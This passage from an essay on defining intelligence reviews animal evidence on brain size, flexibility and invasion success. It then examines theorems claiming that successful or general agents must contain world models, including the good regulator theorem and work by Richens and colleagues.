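Earlier studies found similar results for birds. In *Behavioural flexibility predicts invasion success in birds introduced to New Zealand*, Sol and Lefebvre (2000) measured flexibility more directly by counting foraging innovations, which are reports in the short notes of bird journals of a species eating something new or feeding in a new way. In 2005, Sol, Lefebvre and others extended the work to more than 600 introductions worldwide. Birds with relatively large brains were again more likely to establish themselves, as were birds with more recorded innovations. The researchers concluded that large brains help by making birds more inventive, rather than through some other trait that accompanies them.

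One difficulty is that people do not choose animals for release at random. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) found that introduced mammals have larger and more frequent litters and longer reproductive lives than other mammals. Among the introduced species, those with larger litters were also more likely to establish themselves, whereas Sol and colleagues had found no effect of the number of young per year. The two teams counted success differently. If a species established itself in one of the ten places where it was released, Capellini and colleagues counted a success, while Sol and colleagues counted one success and nine failures.

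Capellini and colleagues did not test brain size, so their results do not contradict the link between brain size and survival in new habitats. But lifespan may be a confound, because they found weaker evidence that a long reproductive life also helps, and large-brained mammals tend to live long. Sol and colleagues controlled for diet, habitat and fecundity, but not for lifespan.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found that amphibians and reptiles with relatively large brains were more successful in six of seven regions of the world, the exception being Australasia. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that brain size had no effect in 133 introductions of 17 fish species. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order*, a 2023 study of parrots in the United States, also found no effect, and only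 the time since a species first arrived predicted whether it was breeding there. These null results are weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the fish analysis covered few species and nearly all parrots have large brains, which leaves less variation to study.

Cities are another new habitat, and two studies of urban birds disagree. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* reports that relative brain size was related to which species had moved into newly built-up areas. But Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015), in *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*, compared 93 sites in Oslo with the surrounding forests and farmland, and found that the birds common in the city were mostly those common just outside it. Researchers who ignore how many birds have the chance to move in could mistake abundance for adaptability, as could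 researchers who study introduced species but ignore how many animals were released.

### Steadier populations in variable climates

Some birds face large changes in conditions every year. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, used annual counts of 126 North American land birds to find out whether large brains help with these as well. For each species, they separated real year-to-year swings in numbers from long-term trends and from differences between observers. The smaller the swings, the more stable the population. Their statistical model had roughly this form:

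```
stability = a + b·brain + c·variability + d·(brain × variability) + effects of other traits
```

Here "brain" is relative brain size and "variability" describes the climate. If large brains protect birds against variable conditions in particular, *d* should be positive, and it was. Species with small brains had less stable populations in more variable climates, while species with large brains had fairly stable populations everywhere. Migratory birds also had stable populations everywhere, presumably because they leave before the worst of the winter. The full model explained 22% of the variation in stability. A further check that accounted for the effect of crowding on population growth could include only 27 species, and its result was of borderline statistical significance.

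A correlation between large brains and variable climates in birds could have arisen in two ways. If large brains evolved in such climates, the birds' success there shows only that they had adapted to those conditions through natural selection. If large brains came first, the birds coped with new conditions by using an ability that had evolved for other reasons, which is closer to what definitions of intelligence describe.

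Fristoe and colleagues reconstructed the evolutionary history of 1,288 non-migratory bird species, and their results favour the view that large brains evolved before birds moved into variable climates. Large-brained lineages were more likely to move from stable to variable climates, but large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable climates than in stable ones. Parrots and hornbills, for example, seem to have evolved large brains in mild climates, where they still have to keep track of fruit that ripens at different times and places.

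Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, found larger brains in species exposed to more environmental variation, but could not tell whether those brains evolved before or after the birds moved into variable environments. On oceanic islands, larger brains seem to have evolved after the birds arrived. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* found that the ancestors of island birds had brains no larger than those of their mainland relatives. Small-brained pigeons and rails commonly colonize islands, as do large-brained crows and parrots. Climate may be only a small part of the explanation for brain size. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, studied 1,886 species and found that how chicks develop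 and how adults find food had highly significant effects on it.

### Ravens and grouse

WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019) gives ravens and Canada jays as examples of large-brained northern birds. Grouse winter in the same regions, but their brains are among the smallest of any bird for their size. Fristoe and Botero (2019) showed in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* that grouse fit a wider pattern. In most of the world, the relative brain sizes of year-round resident birds follow a bell curve. In the regions with the harshest and least predictable winters, large and small brains are both more common than expected by chance, and medium ones are almost absent. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions show no such gap, so winter is probably the cause.

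The small-brained residents survive on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are plentiful even in deep snow but can only be digested with a large gut. They also have large bodies, which keep in heat and store fat, and they lay many eggs, so their numbers recover quickly after a bad year. Large-brained birds need richer food and raise fewer young. Brains and guts both use a lot of energy, so few birds can support a large brain and a large gut.

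Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is too small to solve the problems of winter but requires enough resources to rule out the other solution. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Growth is 1, minus the share of adults that die in a year, plus the number of new adults per existing adult.

| Relative brain size | Adults that die | New adults per adult | Growth per year |
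|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Large | 25% | 0.30 | 1.05 |

The small-brained and large-brained populations both grow, although twice as many of the small-brained adults die each year. The medium-brained population loses four-fifths of its members in ten years.

This is a problem for any definition based on success. If intelligence is doing well in an environment, a grouse and a raven that both survive the winter are equally intelligent there, and the grouse may even rank higher. One could make a similar objection with cockroaches and bacteria, but their lives have little in common with those of the animals people compare them with, whereas grouse and ravens both need to eat in the same snowy conditions.

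Legg and Hutter could reply that the gut and the eggs belong to the environment, since their formula credits an agent only for its choice of actions. This is right in principle, but nobody can test a raven's brain in a grouse's body. A more practical approach is to vary the problem. Eating needles works in any winter as long as there are conifers. If the trees died, the grouse would have few alternatives, whereas ravens, which follow wolves to their kills and feed at carcasses, might find other food. A species' survival in one habitat, even a highly variable one, is therefore poor evidence that it is flexible. A link between brain size and survival across hundreds of species is better evidence, although it probably understates what flexibility contributes, because some small-brained species succeed by other means.

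### What brain size stands for

The large comparisons of habitats used brain size as a substitute for flexibility, which none of them measured. Brain size is convenient because museums and journals have figures for thousands of species, but it is unclear whether to use relative or absolute size. Sol and colleagues found that relative but not absolute brain size predicted success in new places. In the largest experimental comparison of self-control, absolute brain size was the better predictor. Whatever helps mammals settle in a new country may therefore differ from what that experiment measured.

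The number of neurons may be a better guide than either. The commentary *Bird brains* reports that songbird and parrot brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size, with more of them in the forebrain. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that some crows match apes in a test of restraint despite having much smaller brains, and these neuron counts could explain why.

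Counts of innovations measure flexibility more directly and record what animals do in the wild. But they depend on someone seeing the behaviour, so a rare bird of remote forests will have few recorded innovations however inventive it is. They also count easy and hard achievements together. A bird that eats an unfamiliar berry may merely be unfussy, while learning to open a container is harder. Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009), in *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, found that new techniques, rather than new foods, accounted for the link between innovation and brain size. This supports the idea that innovations reflect cognition, but it also means that a simple total is a crude measure.

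Problem-solving tests do not depend on chance observations. *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, a comparison of two related lizards, treats an animal as intelligent if it solves relevant new problems quickly, can solve one problem in several ways, and can solve several kinds of problem. Most experiments on many species test only part of this definition. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem, but it calls the claim that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial".

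### Thirty-six species and two tests of restraint

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues reported tests of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the two tasks they used. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the A-not-B task, an animal finds food several times in one place, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. Searching in the old place counts as a mistake.

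Species with larger brains did better, but the size of their social groups predicted performance poorly. Both tasks are simple enough to give to many species, and the second resembles the rat's problem when food moves to the other fork of a maze. But they mainly test whether an animal can stop itself making a movement. Psychologists usually use the term self-control for more demanding abilities, such as giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* treats inhibiting movement, waiting for a reward, short-term memory and switching between rules as partly separate abilities, so an animal that does well at one may not do well at the others. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird scored high on the cylinder task despite its small brain.

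A reanalysis published in May 2025, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, weakens the broad conclusion further. The A-not-B task uses three cups, so an animal searching at random would be right a third of the time. Only monkeys and apes reliably did better. The link between score and brain size was also significant only among monkeys and apes, as MacLean and colleagues had already reported. If the other animals ignored the middle cup, they would have been right half the time by guessing, so their lower scores would suggest that they kept returning to the cup where the food had been hidden before.

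This is a good reason not to treat the A-not-B results as a general law about brains, but it gives weaker support to the reanalysis's conclusion that self-control is unique to monkeys and apes. The comparison with chance included three bird species and one rodent, and a sample that small could easily miss a real ability. The crows' results on other tests of restraint are also evidence against that conclusion.

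### Is there a general factor?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical general factor, *g*. If animals had something similar, an animal's score on one test would be a rough guide to its other abilities. *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), a review by Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik, found the evidence consistent with a general factor in rodents and primates.

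The best-known experiment is on mice. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their results. This sounds like more than it is. If *n* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share that the main factor accounts for is:

```
share = [1 + (n − 1)·r] / n
```

With five unrelated tests, the share would still be 20%. A correlation of just over 0.2 between the tests is enough to raise it to 38%, so a mouse's score in one task was a rather poor guide to its score in another.

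Even a strong general factor could arise without any general ability to learn, because a frightened or unhealthy mouse may do badly at everything. Burkart and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show that the factor reflects general intelligence, especially in primates. Their critics doubt that a statistical pattern can show how a mind is organised, because separate abilities that depend on the same genes or the same food supply would also vary together. Burkart and colleagues think animals have some specialised skills that develop automatically and others that they build up through general learning.

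Differences within a species also reveal little about differences between species. Mice that are good at mazes may also be good at telling smells apart, but this doesn't imply that a species with good spatial memory is good at anything else. A general factor is also different from generality in a single agent. If every mouse could do every task equally well, there would be no variation from which to find a factor, even though each mouse would be highly general.

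### Guppies bred for larger brains

Species differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of brain size. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues came closer by breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains. As *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains, they could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first. They began with three groups of 75 pairs. In each group, the offspring of the parents with the largest brains for their body length started one line, and the offspring of those with the smallest started another. The researchers repeated this selection in each generation.

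*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size after only two generations. By the fifth generation the difference was about 15%, and the larger brains had about 12% more neurons. Because the fish shared recent ancestors and lived in the same conditions, a difference in learning between the lines would be hard to attribute to habitat or upbringing.

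Females from the large-brained lines did better at a task that required learning which number of symbols led to food. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In a later experiment that supported this interpretation, large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014, *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*).

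The advantage does not seem to extend to every kind of flexibility. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* describes a test of 96 female fish in which the rewarded choice kept changing. A fish that understood the pattern could switch as soon as the food failed to appear. Large-brained fish learned and remembered better overall but were no more likely to use this efficient strategy.

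Temperament complicates the results. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, found that the large-brained lines were also more "proactive", a personality type biologists associate with boldness. A bold fish may explore a maze sooner and so learn it sooner, even if it learns no more from each attempt.

Larger brains also had drawbacks. In the original experiment, the large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced fewer young, the same trade-off that Fristoe and Botero found across bird species. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large brains helped female guppies, but not males, to survive when they lived with a predator. Breeding for brain size thus changed how well the fish learned, but whether they benefited depended on their sex and on what they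 had to cope with.

### When a reliable cue becomes a trap

Some rapid environmental changes make an animal's usual response harmful. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. A cue that used to lead animals to food, mates or safety still attracts them, but now leads them to something worse.

Female mayflies have to lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarised light reflected from its surface. Before there were roads, almost nothing else in the landscape reflected light this way. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that mayflies were mating above dry asphalt roads and laying their eggs on them. Dark, smooth asphalt can polarise light more strongly than a stream does, so the insects may find it more attractive than water, but eggs laid there dry out and die.

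The preference for asphalt can turn a growing mayfly population into a shrinking one. Suppose each female who lays in water leaves 1.5 daughters that survive to breed, and a new road makes up a fifth of the shiny surfaces in a valley. If mayflies chose among these surfaces at random, a fifth of the eggs would be lost and the population would still grow by 20% each generation. If asphalt attracted them so strongly that 40% laid on the road, the population would shrink by 10% each generation, to about a third of its original size after ten generations, even though the stream was as good a habitat as before and there was still plenty of it.

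Learning could not help an adult mayfly much, because it lives for a few days at most and a female never finds out what became of her eggs. Even an animal that learns well may not get the chance. The northern quoll, a cat-sized Australian marsupial, eats frogs and also attacks cane toads, which people brought to Australia in 1935 and which are poisonous enough to kill it. In 2010 Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine reported a way to teach quolls to avoid toads. They fed captive quolls small dead toads containing a nausea-inducing drug, then released the quolls where toads were present. The trained quolls survived longer than untrained ones. Quolls evidently could learn to avoid toads after a single bad experience, but in the wild attacking a toad often killed them before they could learn.

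## What broad success shows about an agent's inner workings

A quoll that avoids toads after one bad meal has evidently kept some information about toads. A mayfly finds water by a fixed response to polarised light and apparently needs to know nothing about streams. Both can do well for a long time, so it is unclear whether an agent that succeeds in many environments must contain anything in particular. The usual candidate is a world model, which is information inside the agent from which someone could predict the effects of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires a world model to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, much as a subway map can ignore distances.

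### The good regulator theorem

Ashby, who built the homeostat, also co-wrote the best-known argument that models are necessary. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a hunter's brain responds to a pheasant's flight. Conant and Ashby measure the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

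Suppose a room is cold on half of all days and mild on the rest, and a regulator can switch on a heater. The room is comfortable if it is heated on a cold day or left alone on a mild one. Otherwise it is freezing or stifling. The best regulator heats the room only on cold days, so its action depends on the room's state. Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this kind of mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions.

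In their proof, they suppose that an optimal regulator responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Using one response more often could make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which would mean the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only when the outcome stays the same. Choosing one of these responses for each state gives a simpler regulator that does just as well and maps each state to one action.

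This proves less than the title claims. If the room has two identical heaters, a regulator that picks one at random is just as successful without being a mapping. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex". More seriously, a mapping can assign the same action to every state. If the heater cuts out by itself once the room is warm, the best regulator leaves it on every day, and its behaviour contains no information about the weather. Low entropy also does not require a good outcome, since a regulator that froze the room every day would minimise entropy too. The proof therefore gives little support to their conclusion that a successful brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

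*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, but it redefines having a model in terms of beliefs that an observer attributes to the agent. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by a degree a minute when the heating is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating on at 19 and off at 21. An observer can say that it "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 while the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 while it is off. These beliefs change sensibly. After a minute of heating, a room at 19 or 20 must be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the heating goes off and the new belief is "20 or 21", which is vaguer than the reading but consistent with it.

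An observer can always attribute consistent beliefs to an agent that keeps things within bounds, but those beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door in place but has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, as a detective's would with each new clue. Virgo and colleagues accept that the attributed model depends on the observer as much as on the agent. Success at one regulation task is therefore poor evidence of what an agent contains.

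### Coping with changes to the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret under a wide enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others, and how strongly. Regret is the best achievable average reward minus the agent's own. If the best policy earns 0.8 and the agent earns 0.7, its regret is 0.1.

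The proof works by finding the point where the agent changes its bet. Suppose a switch may control a lamp. An agent that can see neither bets on whether the lamp is on, and wins 1 if it is right. An experimenter tells the agent how she has interfered and watches only its bets. When she forces the switch up, the lamp is on 80% of the time, and the agent bets "on". From that bet, she can infer only that the lamp's probability of being on is above one half.

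To find the number, she holds a lottery. With probability *q* she only forces the switch up, and otherwise she also forces the lamp off. The best bet changes from "off" to "on" when:

```
0.8 × q = 0.5,   so   q = 0.625
```

If she doesn't know the 0.8, she can find it by raising *q* until the bet changes and dividing 0.5 by that value of *q*. She then repeats the procedure with the switch forced down, this time mixing in cases where she forces the lamp on. If this shows that the lamp is on only 10% of the time when the switch is forced down, the switch must affect the lamp. An agent that had only noticed that the two go together could not have bet correctly every time, because it could not have ruled out that the lamp was moving the switch.

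With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent may bet wrongly whenever the two bets are nearly equal in value. Its choice could then change anywhere between *q* = 0.56 and *q* = 0.69, and the experimenter could conclude only that the probability lies between about 0.73 and 0.89. In general, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

The result requires the agent to cope with interference in every variable that influences its reward, including variables it cannot see. The agent's decisions must not affect those variables, although Richens and Everitt expect that a longer proof could remove this condition. They also exclude tasks in which one decision is always best, and a few finely balanced environments. The experimenter tells the agent about each change, which makes its task easier. An agent that copes without being told could also cope if told, so the result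 applies to it too.

Few real agents meet the main condition. Boult and colleagues' cart-and-pole agent coped with altered gravity even though its physics was outdated, but we can infer very little causal knowledge from a few successes of this kind. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete causal model, which seems right. In the lamp example, bets made only with the switch up give no information about what happens when it is down.

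### Reaching many goals

The environment can also stay the same while the goals vary. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that can pursue sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, as well as goals that offer a choice between such sequences. Regret here is a proportion, so an agent with a regret of δ succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

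Suppose a robot's world consists of a near room and a far room. Pushing the door from the near room takes the robot through 70% of the time, and pushing it from the far room always brings the robot back. The robot's first action announces whether it will get through at most *r* times or more than *r* times in ten pushes from the near room. Its goal is to make those ten pushes, not counting the first action, and get the result it announced.

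| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Chance of more than *r* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most |

The best choice changes at 7, so somebody who saw only the robot's announcements could estimate that the door lets it through 7 times in 10. If the robot succeeded only half as often as the best possible agent, the change might come at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts would give a finer estimate. Repeating the method for every state and action recovers a model of the whole environment, with an error of at most:

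```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

P is the true probability and *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence the agent can handle. For the door, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals reveals P to within about 0.07. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate reveals P just as precisely if it can handle 901 sub-goals. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain a model, because it has to identify the action most likely to work but not estimate how likely it is to work.

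The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions for agents with a regret below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent can announce its choice and then wander at random until it has made all its attempts, so only the announcement requires knowledge. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could succeed without this knowledge.

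The theorem is therefore less impressive than its title suggests. Asking a robot to choose between "at most seven" and "more than seven" is close to asking how often the door opens, so we should expect good answers to contain the probability. A robot could make coffee in thousands of kitchens without ever facing such a choice.

Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also suffice, and their experiment gives some support to a broader claim than the theorem's. They trained agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, yet the models recovered from the agents were fairly accurate on average. These models became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. But the environment was small, and the goals were still of the kind the theorem describes.

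This theorem assumes that the world's rules never change, so it applies to new goals in a familiar world but not to new conditions. Coping with changed conditions requires strictly more knowledge. For example, if a switch and a lamp always change together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which controls the other. It needs to know this once somebody interferes with one of them.

### Robots without a central model

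In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He divided their control into parallel activities that each linked perception directly to action, with no central system. For example, one circuit might turn a robot away from nearby objects while another drives it forward. Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can check its surroundings again has less need to remember them.

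These robots probably do not contradict the theorems. Avoiding obstacles mostly means choosing the next action, which requires no model of the environment. Brooks also seems to have been rejecting something narrower than his title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a historical review, quotes him on the assumption in traditional AI that a robot needs an objective model in which it identifies and tracks each object. Neither theorem requires a model like that. The recovered model is implicit in the agent's choices, and the information behind it could be scattered across many circuits.

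Richens and colleagues argue that their result removes a key reason for training agents without an explicit model, since the agents have to learn one anyway. This doesn't quite follow, because an agent might acquire the same information more easily by practising tasks than by learning a separate model, just as people can learn to ride a bicycle without studying mechanics.

Coelho Mollo examines the related hypothesis that intelligent behaviour comes from computation on internal representations. A representation here is a state that the agent uses because it carries information about something outside the agent. He points out that inflexible behaviour may involve representations too, so merely having them does not explain intelligence. A better explanation is that very general and flexible agents can store pieces of information, reuse them and combine them in new ways, somewhat as speakers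 combine words.

Rich representations explain only part of intelligence. An animal that is flexible only in finding its way may need nothing richer than a map, and simpler structures may be enough for less flexible behaviour. Intelligent behaviour also depends on the body and the surroundings, as when people use landmarks or written notes instead of memory. This is a good reason not to include rich representations in the definition of intelligence. Coelho Mollo's hypothesis is also stronger than what Richens and colleagues prove, because it counts a state as a representation only if the agent uses it. Their theorems show that a model is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent plans with it. The notes GPT-6 Astra wrote about the rules during its games are more direct evidence that an agent uses a model.

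### Definitions that put prediction first

If broad success requires predictive information, one might define intelligence as the ability to predict. Chen finds this more promising than definitions based on intelligence tests, problem-solving, reward, adaptation or efficient learning, but objects that it leaves out how predictions lead to useful behaviour. Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore adds the ability to benefit from predictions, which Chen calls "gainability".

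Both parts matter because a player can predict without benefiting or the reverse, as the game with two coins shows. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. A player who knows these figures but says "one" out of habit wins half as often as a player who always says "two" and has never thought about the coins.

The lucky player would fail if the coins or the prizes changed often enough. For agents that meet the conditions of the theorems, success already implies predictive information, so also requiring prediction adds little. Requiring benefit does add something, because an agent can have an accurate model and still plan badly. So Chen's definition is closer to Legg and Hutter's than it looks, and it has some of the same problems. Benefit depends on resources as well as intelligence, and someone still has to decide which predictions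 matter. A two-part definition also needs a way to compare an agent that predicts better with one that gains more.

### Stored knowledge or intelligence

These theorems show that broad success is evidence of what an agent knows, but not of how it came to know it. Both papers say that the agent must have "learned" its model, but the proofs use only the agent's choices. A designer could have written the model into the program, or natural selection could have built it into an animal. Block's look-up table would also meet the theorems' conditions if its entries covered the required goals, because the method for recovering the model does not depend on the agent's internal workings. The model's origin matters to Wang and Chollet, but not to Legg and Hutter.

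The number of possible goals helps to rule out such a table. In a world with two states and two actions, a full list of transition probabilities has eight entries, while Cifuentes's formula gives around 10⁷⁷ goals with two sub-goals. An agent with limited memory that does well on goals drawn at random from that set must rely on something more compact, but it may have received that knowledge ready-made.

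The theorems also leave out agents that have to learn about a new environment, and these matter most for unforeseen conditions. A robot that has never touched the door cannot know whether to announce "at most seven" or "more than seven", even if it would learn quickly. It therefore fails the test at first, while a robot with the right probability built in passes immediately. Richens and Everitt likewise consider agents that adapt without further training.

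A tester could avoid this problem by applying the recovery method more than once. If the model recovered from a robot's choices is poor before the robot has tried the door and accurate after twenty attempts, the robot has learned something its designer did not supply. The number of attempts it needs would then measure how efficiently it learns, at least among agents with similar prior knowledge.
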